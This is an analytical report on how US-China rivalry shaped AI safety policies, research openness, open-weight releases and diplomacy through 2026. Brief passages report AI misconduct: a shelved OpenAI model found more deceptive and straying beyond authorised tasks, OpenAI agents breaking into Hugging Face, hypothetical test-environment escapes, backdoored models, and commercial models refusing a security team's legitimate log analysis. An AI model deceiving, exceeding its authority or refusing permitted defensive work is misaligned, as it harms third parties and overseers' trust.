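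American race talk may also make safety work harder in China. Samm Sacks of New America was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark at one meeting, but it fits the models in which hostile talk on one side changes behaviour on the other.

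### What the companies changed

The companies' safety policies refer to competitors more than to countries. Under a provision from April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements after a competitor's risky release, but it must first confirm that the risks have changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

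Other companies had similar provisions. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of some protections might depend on whether other developers adopted them. Anthropic's 2024 policy let it lower its safeguards if a competitor had reached a dangerous level of ability without such safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little risk.

That reasoning works fairly well for misuse. If criminals can already get instructions for a weapon from one model, they gain little from a second. The reasoning works badly for loss of control, because every poorly controlled model adds another chance of an accident. If each model has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, a second raises the total risk from 5 to almost 10 percent.

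In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its 2023 commitment to unilaterally stop training more capable models if it did not have the required safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to stop alone while competitors continued. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Time reported that the company would now consider a delay if it believed it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

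Models of races predict this, since only a developer with a lead can take extra care without falling behind. It is also a large retreat from what Anthropic had promised, because Anthropic can now continue when it is behind or level, even if it thinks the danger is serious. Its rivals in this decision were mainly OpenAI and Google, though China had an indirect part. Anthropic complained that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and made little progress on safety rules, and a rule binding every American lab would have removed much of Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone.

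Testing time and staff are harder to track, since companies differ in what they count as safety work. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Fortune reported the next year that the team never received it. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, and its co-leader Jan Leike had resigned, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test OpenAI's o3 model, while testers of GPT-4 had had six months. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Both could be right, but shorter testing periods give outsiders less time to find problems that automated tests miss.

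In all of these cases the pressure came from customers and other companies. An American lab would still have felt most of it if nobody had named China as the rival.

### Lower standards for military AI

Military AI is different because the rival is a foreign army. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that people who warn of an arms race with China use it to justify lower safety standards for military systems. They complain that AI companies have borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and weakened their meanings. An engineer has to know how much risk society will accept, then show that a system stays below that limit. Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI, so in practice developers choose their own.

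They contrast this with the views of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk of everyday life, and that designers should aim far lower. He thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which to accept.

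Starr did this work during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, so his example counts against the idea that rivalry must lower standards. Khlaaf and West make a good case that the standards for AI are vague, but they don't compare which weapons passed or failed before and after talk of a race with China began. Warnings about China could also help their case, since an army that fears a capable enemy has good reason to reject a targeting system the enemy could fool.

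### When developers slowed down anyway

Companies have taken some precautions despite competition. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed a description of these agreements from its website later that month without explanation. Fear of Chinese spies also gives companies a selfish reason to guard their models, which protects the models from criminals too.

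OpenAI's decisions in the second half of 2026 are the clearest counter-evidence. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, Axios reported. An eleven-day halt from 20 September covered both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

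These sacrifices were small. The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company also had commercial reasons to be careful after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, since customers don't want software that breaks into other people's computers. But a model of the race in which every delay is fatal would not predict the pauses, or that OpenAI would give up a planned release while competing closely with Anthropic and Google.

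Trump, too, accepted more than his language suggested. In September he rejected the executives' call to slow down because he saw AI leadership as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Yet within three weeks he announced an accord on AI concerns with the leaders of six large American technology companies, according to *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026). Like the June order, the accord was voluntary.

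### What the public would give up

Americans seem to value AI safety rules more than speed. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's think tank, which has long urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Gallup did not ask respondents to weigh safety against the risk of losing to China, so the result may overstate how many would still favor the rules during a campaign about the race.

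*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports an experiment that comes closer to testing the effect of such a campaign. In 2018 they gave 2,000 Americans different texts about AI and China. Some read a nationalist message, others read about the risks of an arms race or the two peoples' common humanity, and a control group read none of these. All then said how strongly they agreed that the US should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, and that it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

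On average, people weakly agreed with both cooperation and military investment. Those who had read about the risks of an arms race clearly favored cooperation, while the other groups, including those who had read the nationalist message, supported the two policies about equally. Naming China as a competitor therefore didn't by itself turn people against cooperation. But Zhang and Dafoe did not ask about safety rules for companies, and they ran the experiment four years before ChatGPT, when few respondents had any experience of the technology.

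## Did naming a rival make AI research more closed?

The leading American labs now publish much less about how they build their models than they did in 2015. Since then, Chinese companies have given away models that nearly match American ones from a few months earlier, and scientists in the two countries have found it harder to work together. China was the named rival in some of these changes but not all.

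### Publishing less

Before OpenAI's founders talked about China, they already expected to publish less. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk, Altman and Brockman that as they came closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He feared that someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware could use OpenAI's work to build unsafe AI. In the meantime, he thought sharing everything would help with recruiting. Musk replied "Yup". In the email, which is included in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Sutskever named no country or company as the unscrupulous party.

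In its 2018 charter, OpenAI similarly expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing, although sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. It released the model in stages, and the largest version came out 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). OpenAI said at the time that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

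By 2023 OpenAI was also giving competition as a reason for secrecy. It withheld GPT-4's size, training data and methods, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" in its technical report. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. When OpenAI hid o1's step-by-step reasoning from users in September 2024, it again listed competitive advantage among its reasons.

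Google DeepMind also became more guarded about publishing its research, and Google had reason to be careful after OpenAI's success with the transformer. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a tougher review of papers and a six-month embargo on some generative AI work to stop competitors from benefiting (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

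The change also shows up at scientific conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) covers five AI conferences from 2014 to 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell, though a surge of university papers could also have lowered it. The company papers that still appear document their methods better than before, perhaps because they are closer to academic research.

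That peak came soon after Americans began to name China, so timing alone can't rule China out as a cause. But the labs first justified secrecy by the risk of misuse, and later by competition from other companies. Foreign governments came up mainly in arguments like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024, that Chinese spies could steal the labs' algorithms. By then the labs had chosen secrecy for other reasons.

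Secrecy may have led some of DeepMind's staff to leave. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks where researchers work, found that in the spring of 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for each one who left, and in the summer of 2026 about two. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the publication rules. But a quarter of those who left in the past year went to Anthropic and 14 percent to OpenAI. Both companies also keep their best methods private, so a wish to publish can't have been the main motive for most of the people who joined them. Those people also took what they knew to DeepMind's competitors, which an embargo on papers doesn't prevent.

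### One rival, two policies on open weights

Meta began releasing the weights of its Llama models in 2023, and both opponents and supporters of the practice soon cited China. Opponents argued that American companies should keep their weights private because China would copy whatever it could download, while supporters argued that the companies should give good models away because the world would build on whichever free ones were best.

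Arguments for restricting open models and for promoting them, both based on rivalry with China, came up within days of each other in November 2024. Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta answered that it had not authorised this, and that one outdated model hardly mattered when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. It then opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, arguing that American open models should prevail over Chinese ones.

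Zuckerberg had defended open weights that July in an open letter. He wrote that closing models to keep them from China "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies", because spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. He also had commercial reasons. Commey notes that Meta promoted Llama as costing about half as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4o and acknowledged that the company would benefit if many people built on Llama.

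In August 2025, after DeepSeek had released R1, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Altman said he wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States". The White House had endorsed open-weight models in its AI Action Plan two weeks earlier.

The two arguments conflict less if they apply to different models. A frontier model could help Chinese developers a great deal, while a model well behind the frontier gives them little they don't already have and may still win users abroad. OpenAI's policy fits this distinction, since it kept its best models closed. The compromise works only while the second-best American models are better than the free Chinese ones, and by 2026 they often weren't.

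### Whom does withholding a model delay?

Zuckerberg's claim that closing models would not work is partly about time, and Commey offers a simple way to analyse it. Suppose a lab withholds a model useful for both attack and defence. Other groups will look for a substitute, perhaps by stealing the weights, training on the model's outputs or waiting for a foreign release. If a group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and its chance of still having none after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to the group, an immediate release adds q × e^(−λt) to the value the group could otherwise expect to have after t years.

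In Commey's main example, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, while defenders such as hospitals and volunteer programmers take 1.43 years. After one year, an adversary has a 39 percent chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender has a 50 percent chance. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it therefore holds back defenders more. Commey also considers a model that is somewhat more useful to adversaries, with usefulness set at 1.10 for them and 0.95 for defenders. Multiplying usefulness by the chance of lacking a substitute gives a gain from release of 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, so release would still help defenders more.

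A petty criminal who can't steal or train a model has a λ near zero, so release adds almost the full value of q. If China would get the capability soon anyway, a lab can largely ignore China in deciding whether to release a model, but it still has to consider everyone else who would download it. The result also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, release adds 0.22 to the defenders and 0.82 to the adversaries. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

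One case from July 2026 shows how withholding can affect defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, its security team wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The team first tried commercial models, but they refused because the material contained real attack commands. It finished the work on its own computers with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2. An American open-weight model might have done as well, and Commey notes that the case doesn't show how often commercial models refuse such work.

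### Did chip controls push China towards open weights?

Chinese companies became the main suppliers of strong open-weight models while the United States was tightening its chip controls. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, by Wang Jin, Nadav Kunievsky, Bowen Lou and colleagues, examines whether the two are connected. It argues that developers who can't count on foreign chips or AI services have more use for models they can alter and run on whatever hardware they have.

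The study combines Chinese policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, American patents and records from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Its main test counts forks, the copies programmers make of a project so they can work on it. The researchers looked at the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Weekly forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project among programmers the study associates with China, and by 0.012 among those it associates with the United States. The difference is about one extra fork per project every eight weeks. After October 2022, Chinese researchers also wrote relatively more about running AI with less computing power.

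The researchers had to guess where the programmers were from the time of day, so they assigned all forks made before 6 p.m. to China and all later ones to the United States. If these are universal times, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" group includes forks made during the working day in India and Europe and the morning in New York. Other events also fell close to the policy dates. DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and that release may have prompted a good deal of copying.

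Forks also show only that programmers used open models, not why companies released them. China's 2021 five-year plan encouraged open-source communities before the first broad controls on AI chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that the advantage of keeping a technology closed was temporary, and that openness helped attract talented people. Meta released Llama's weights even though it had plenty of chips, so another, simpler explanation is that a company that is behind can win users by giving away what the leaders sell.

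The researchers claim only an association between the controls and Chinese companies' release of open models. The controls probably made open models more attractive to Chinese developers, but the study doesn't show that the controls caused the releases.

The study also found that American patents hardly ever mention Alibaba's Qwen models or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies mention both in their papers. It suggests that legal caution may hide how much American businesses use Chinese models.

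### New restrictions in 2026

A company can keep its weights private and still have its model copied through distillation, in which another model is trained on its outputs. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek was doing this with American models. Later that month Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of those exchanges, and outsiders can't check Anthropic's records. But Reuters' review of Chinese papers and patents supports the broader claim that Chinese developers use distillation.

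These accusations gave American labs a genuine China-related reason to close their models further. But any competitor can distil a model, and OpenAI was already hiding o1's reasoning four months before R1 appeared.

American businesses, meanwhile, were adopting Chinese models. The Republican chairs of two House committees objected in a report of 20 November 2026, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and accepted that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. But they called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. The chairs wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

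A company that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers need not send data to China, so the risk is smaller than with a Chinese chatbot. But a developer could train a model to misbehave in rare circumstances, and testers can't reliably rule that out. That is a good reason to keep such models out of power stations, but a weaker reason to worry about a food-delivery company using one for customer service.

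Some of the best Chinese models are closed as well. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, and said the model rivals those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. This was hardly a change of policy, since Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed while giving away smaller ones. Moonshot, which faces the same chip controls, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. Commercial interest explains the difference better than national strategy does, because Alibaba can sell access to a closed model through its large cloud business, while a younger company such as Moonshot has more need to attract developers.

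The Chinese government has begun to restrict exports too. On 16 October it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access to them through websites or apps. It would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

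Even a simple licence requirement would let Beijing refuse to approve a new open model if it decided that the model helped the United States too much.

### The China Initiative

The rivalry affected scientists through the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. The initiative did not target AI in particular. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the government openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted some two dozen. Most of the cases against academics concerned paperwork failures, such as not declaring ties to Chinese institutions on federal grant applications. Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, lost his laboratory after his arrest in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all charges a year later. The Justice Department ended the initiative in early 2022.

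That winter Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them. The researchers acknowledge that frightened people were probably more likely to answer, so the true figures may be lower. Far fewer had left. Returns to China had been rising for years before 2018, and then rose faster in most fields.

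The AI researcher Zhu Songchun was one of those who returned. After he announced in 2019 that he would leave the University of California, Los Angeles, an article on Chinese social media thanked Trump for sending such people home. The article doesn't establish why Zhu left, and China was offering returning scientists money and prestige.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) compared ethnically Chinese researchers with similar groups before and after 2016 to try to separate the effect of political tension from that of China's growing appeal. It found that ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter American doctoral programmes and 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating, and that ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became 8 to 11 percent less productive.

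These effects began around 2016, when Trump was campaigning against China but before most of the formal restrictions. They also appeared among ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries, and among people with a Chinese surname and a non-Chinese first name, who were probably Americans. Applications and enrolments fell more in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues conclude that perceived hostility kept people away more than any rule did. This is the best evidence that naming a rival can do harm by itself, though in 2016 the talk was about trade and spying, not AI.

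The restrictions also affected scientists in China. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, compared Chinese researchers who had worked with American co-authors with others who had worked with Europeans. After 2018, citations of the researchers with American co-authors fell by 6 percent relative to the other group, and their papers in top journals fell by about 9 percent relative to that group. Chinese science kept growing quickly, but Aghion and colleagues estimate that without the restrictions Chinese scientists would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, instead of 60,000.

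Flynn and colleagues, by contrast, found little or no loss of output among researchers in China who had relied on American work. The results may differ because Flynn and colleagues studied people who cited American papers, while Aghion and colleagues studied people who wrote papers with Americans. Researchers in China can still read American papers after losing an American co-author.

### Race and the "arms race"

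In a passage quoted by He and Heeks, the researcher Kerry McInerney argues that talk of an AI arms race with China draws on "older forms of techno-Orientalism and anti-Asian racism" to present China as a threat to American civilisation. Techno-Orientalism is the habit of picturing Asian people as technically brilliant but inhuman or menacing. McInerney points to the 1980s, when Americans feared Japanese industry and there was an increase in racist violence against Asian people in the United States.

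The results of Flynn and colleagues suggest that hostility towards China affected Americans with Chinese surnames, which should not have happened if the hostility were only about a government. People can criticise China's government, or want to stay ahead of its army, without any racial motive, and we can't tell from alarming speeches what the speakers felt.

### Are there fewer joint papers?

Sources conflict on whether the number of AI papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers rose or fell in 2021. Feng, in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, reports a fall, citing the 2022 edition of Stanford's AI Index. The 2023 edition, cited in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), shows a small rise, as does the Emerging Technology Observatory. Two other sources report shares of papers instead. Wagner (2026), in *The Securitization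 of Science*, compares the share of Chinese papers with any foreign co-author across fields, while Scientific American reports the share with American co-authors.

| What was counted | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US-China AI papers | 2020–2021 | From above 10,000 to about 9,660 | Feng |
| Joint US-China AI papers | 2020–2021 | Up 2.1% | *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* |
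| Joint US-China AI papers | 2020–2021 | Up about 3% | Emerging Technology Observatory |
| Share of China's papers with US co-authors, all fields | 2017–2023 | Down 6.4% | Scientific American |
| Share of China's papers with foreign co-authors, computer science, physics and engineering | Since 2018 | Down 3–6 points | Wagner |
| The same share, psychology, nursing and dentistry | Since 2018 | Down 8–24 points | Wagner |

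Joint AI work grew about fourfold between 2010 and 2021, after which growth at least slowed. Later evidence points to a decline. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* links a fall in international work on machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to fewer joint papers by American and Chinese researchers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI papers and found that collaboration peaked between 2017 and 2021. They describe 2022 to 2025 as a period of "strategic bifurcation".

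Wagner cautions that part of the fall in shares occurred simply because Chinese scientists now write so many more papers among themselves. And if American security policy were the main cause, sensitive fields such as computer science should have lost the most foreign partners, but they lost the fewest. Wagner suggests that scientists in fast-moving fields valued their partners enough to put up with the trouble. Chinese computer scientists also began to use fewer security-related words in their titles and abstracts, so some may have kept their partners by describing the work differently.

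### Limits on the Chinese side

China has also put up barriers. Flynn and colleagues note that in 2020 its government stopped encouraging academics to publish in international journals. Unlike the five-year plan for 2016 to 2020, the plans that began in 2021 and 2026 have no separate section on international scientific cooperation. The Quincy Institute warns against concluding from this that Beijing no longer values such cooperation.

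Restrictions on travel are more direct. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might give away secrets, or that the American government might detain them as bargaining chips. The same month, The Information reported that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights and a paper on how it trained the model, so foreigners could still study its work even if it was harder to meet its researchers.

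## Did naming China as the rival prevent cooperation on AI risks?

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on the dangers of AI in May 2024 and did not hold any more until September 2026. The rivalry may not fully explain the gap. American politicians talked more than ever about beating China during those 28 months, but they kept doing so after the meetings resumed, and the two presidents have since announced some modest agreements.

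### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), the discussion was "candid and constructive", and the Americans also complained about misuse of AI, including by China.

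Four people who were there gave a gloomier account in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). They said the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the same article that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap".

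The 2022 chip controls clearly hindered cooperation, but they weren't the only obstacle. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch in Geneva, where American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens China's approach to the one it took in earlier climate talks with the United States, which it used partly to steady the whole relationship. Sullivan thought loss of control seemed abstract to Chinese officials because they were less preoccupied with AGI. If he was right, they would have had little reason to make concessions to prevent it, even with good relations between the two countries.

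In July 2024, Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because Washington had sold weapons to Taiwan. Yet that November, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the promise. It was easy to make because the United States had already said much the same in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and neither government offered the other a way to check that it was being kept. Sullivan valued the agreement as "a breaking of the seal", proof that the two countries could agree on something about AI.

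### The lull of 2025

Sullivan says he urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they were "far more laissez-faire" about AI and did not seem interested. If he is right, their lack of interest had more to do with regulation than with China. The new administration also held back from cooperating with friendly governments. At the Paris summit in February 2025, where JD Vance dismissed concerns about safety as hand-wringing, the United States and Britain declined to sign a declaration on AI that France, India and China signed.

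If the participant Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai was right that the AI Action Plan's opening line hurt Chinese advocates of safety guardrails, race framing did some harm in this period. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that the framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". But the framing did not stop Beijing from proposing cooperation. Three days after the plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang called for a world AI cooperation organisation. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, the Chinese account of the meeting listed AI among the promising areas for joint work. Such offers required little of Beijing and made it look reasonable, so they don't prove that it would have accepted limits on its own AI.

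Washington took up neither offer that year. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He attributed this to the belief that the AI race is winner-takes-all. That spring Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote on X that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard, but within months he was leading the American side in talks with China.

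### Why the talks resumed

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both Beijing and Washington in the spring of 2026, and that officials saw it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into the systems of banks, hospitals and governments. Bessent met the heads of large American banks, came away worried about their defences, and began to favour government reviews of new models.

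Trump discussed AI with Xi in Beijing that May. Asked on Fox News whether they might agree on guardrails, he said it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other". His answer is the most direct evidence that rivalry discouraged cooperation, because the decision was his. But in the same interview he said he wanted some guardrails, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would start a dialogue on AI.

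The two countries had partly swapped roles since the Geneva talks in 2024, when the Americans worried about dangerous AI and the Chinese were dismissive. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that by the summer of 2026, Chinese officials were asking whether the United States regulated its most advanced models strictly enough. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Washington planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Beijing, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*.

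Expectations for US-China talks on AI were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. A Tsinghua University researcher quoted in *China, US Launch AI Dialogue* called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and recommended narrow steps, including a way to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country could mistake the other's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. That danger exists mainly between rivals, so rivalry also gives the two countries a reason to set up an emergency line.

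### What the two governments agreed in September

Xi visited Washington from 24 to 26 September, less than two weeks after Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. The next exchange was due by November.

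Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. An attack on a foreign bank by a swarm of agents would presumably qualify, but a model escaping its test environment without doing damage might not, even though safety researchers would most want to share that kind of early warning.

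Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, immediately set a limit on the talks, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

### Shenzhen, 19 November

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, their third meeting of the year. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug at the airport. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

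BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, reproduced in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not use the phrase "minimum guardrails" or mention military decisions. It reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", and that Trump called for closer cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy.

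The claim about military decisions comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

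These political statements do not legally bind either government, and they are weaker evidence of a deal than the Lima promise, which both governments put in writing. Xi's phrase about human control could cover military decisions, but it could equally refer to runaway AI or to censorship. The word "major" in Bessent's version could allow a drone to pick its own target in a small strike. His version resembles Anthropic's limit on lethal autonomous warfare, for which the Pentagon had punished the company nine months earlier.

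Trump rejected stricter rules the same day, but reports differ on which kind. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". If he said "robust", he was opposing strong domestic laws as well as international ones. "Globalist" seems more likely, since Kratsios had used the word in September. Trump added that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Xi had been asking for safeguards since the September visit, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’: Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026).

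The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day of the meeting, according to Morrison Foerster. Bessent's department had directed the rule, so the official in charge of talking to China about AI was also helping to restrict China's access to it. He saw no contradiction, telling CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that keeping people involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition. The Chinese went ahead with the meeting despite the rule, whereas complaints about chips had taken over the earlier talks in Geneva.

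The G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December gives Trump and Xi another chance to explain what they agreed. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). AI may get little time there, because the two countries' tariff truce expires on 10 January and Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Cooperation between rival companies

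Companies that compete for the same customers have found it easier to work together on safety. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other special access to their models, and each ran its own safety tests on the other's. In one test, Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more things up. TechCrunch reported that soon after the tests Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the joint testing and that he wanted to do more of it.

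Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats, and worrying new abilities. All six are American, but Chinese companies have made some of the same promises. In May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks, Zhipu signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul along with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

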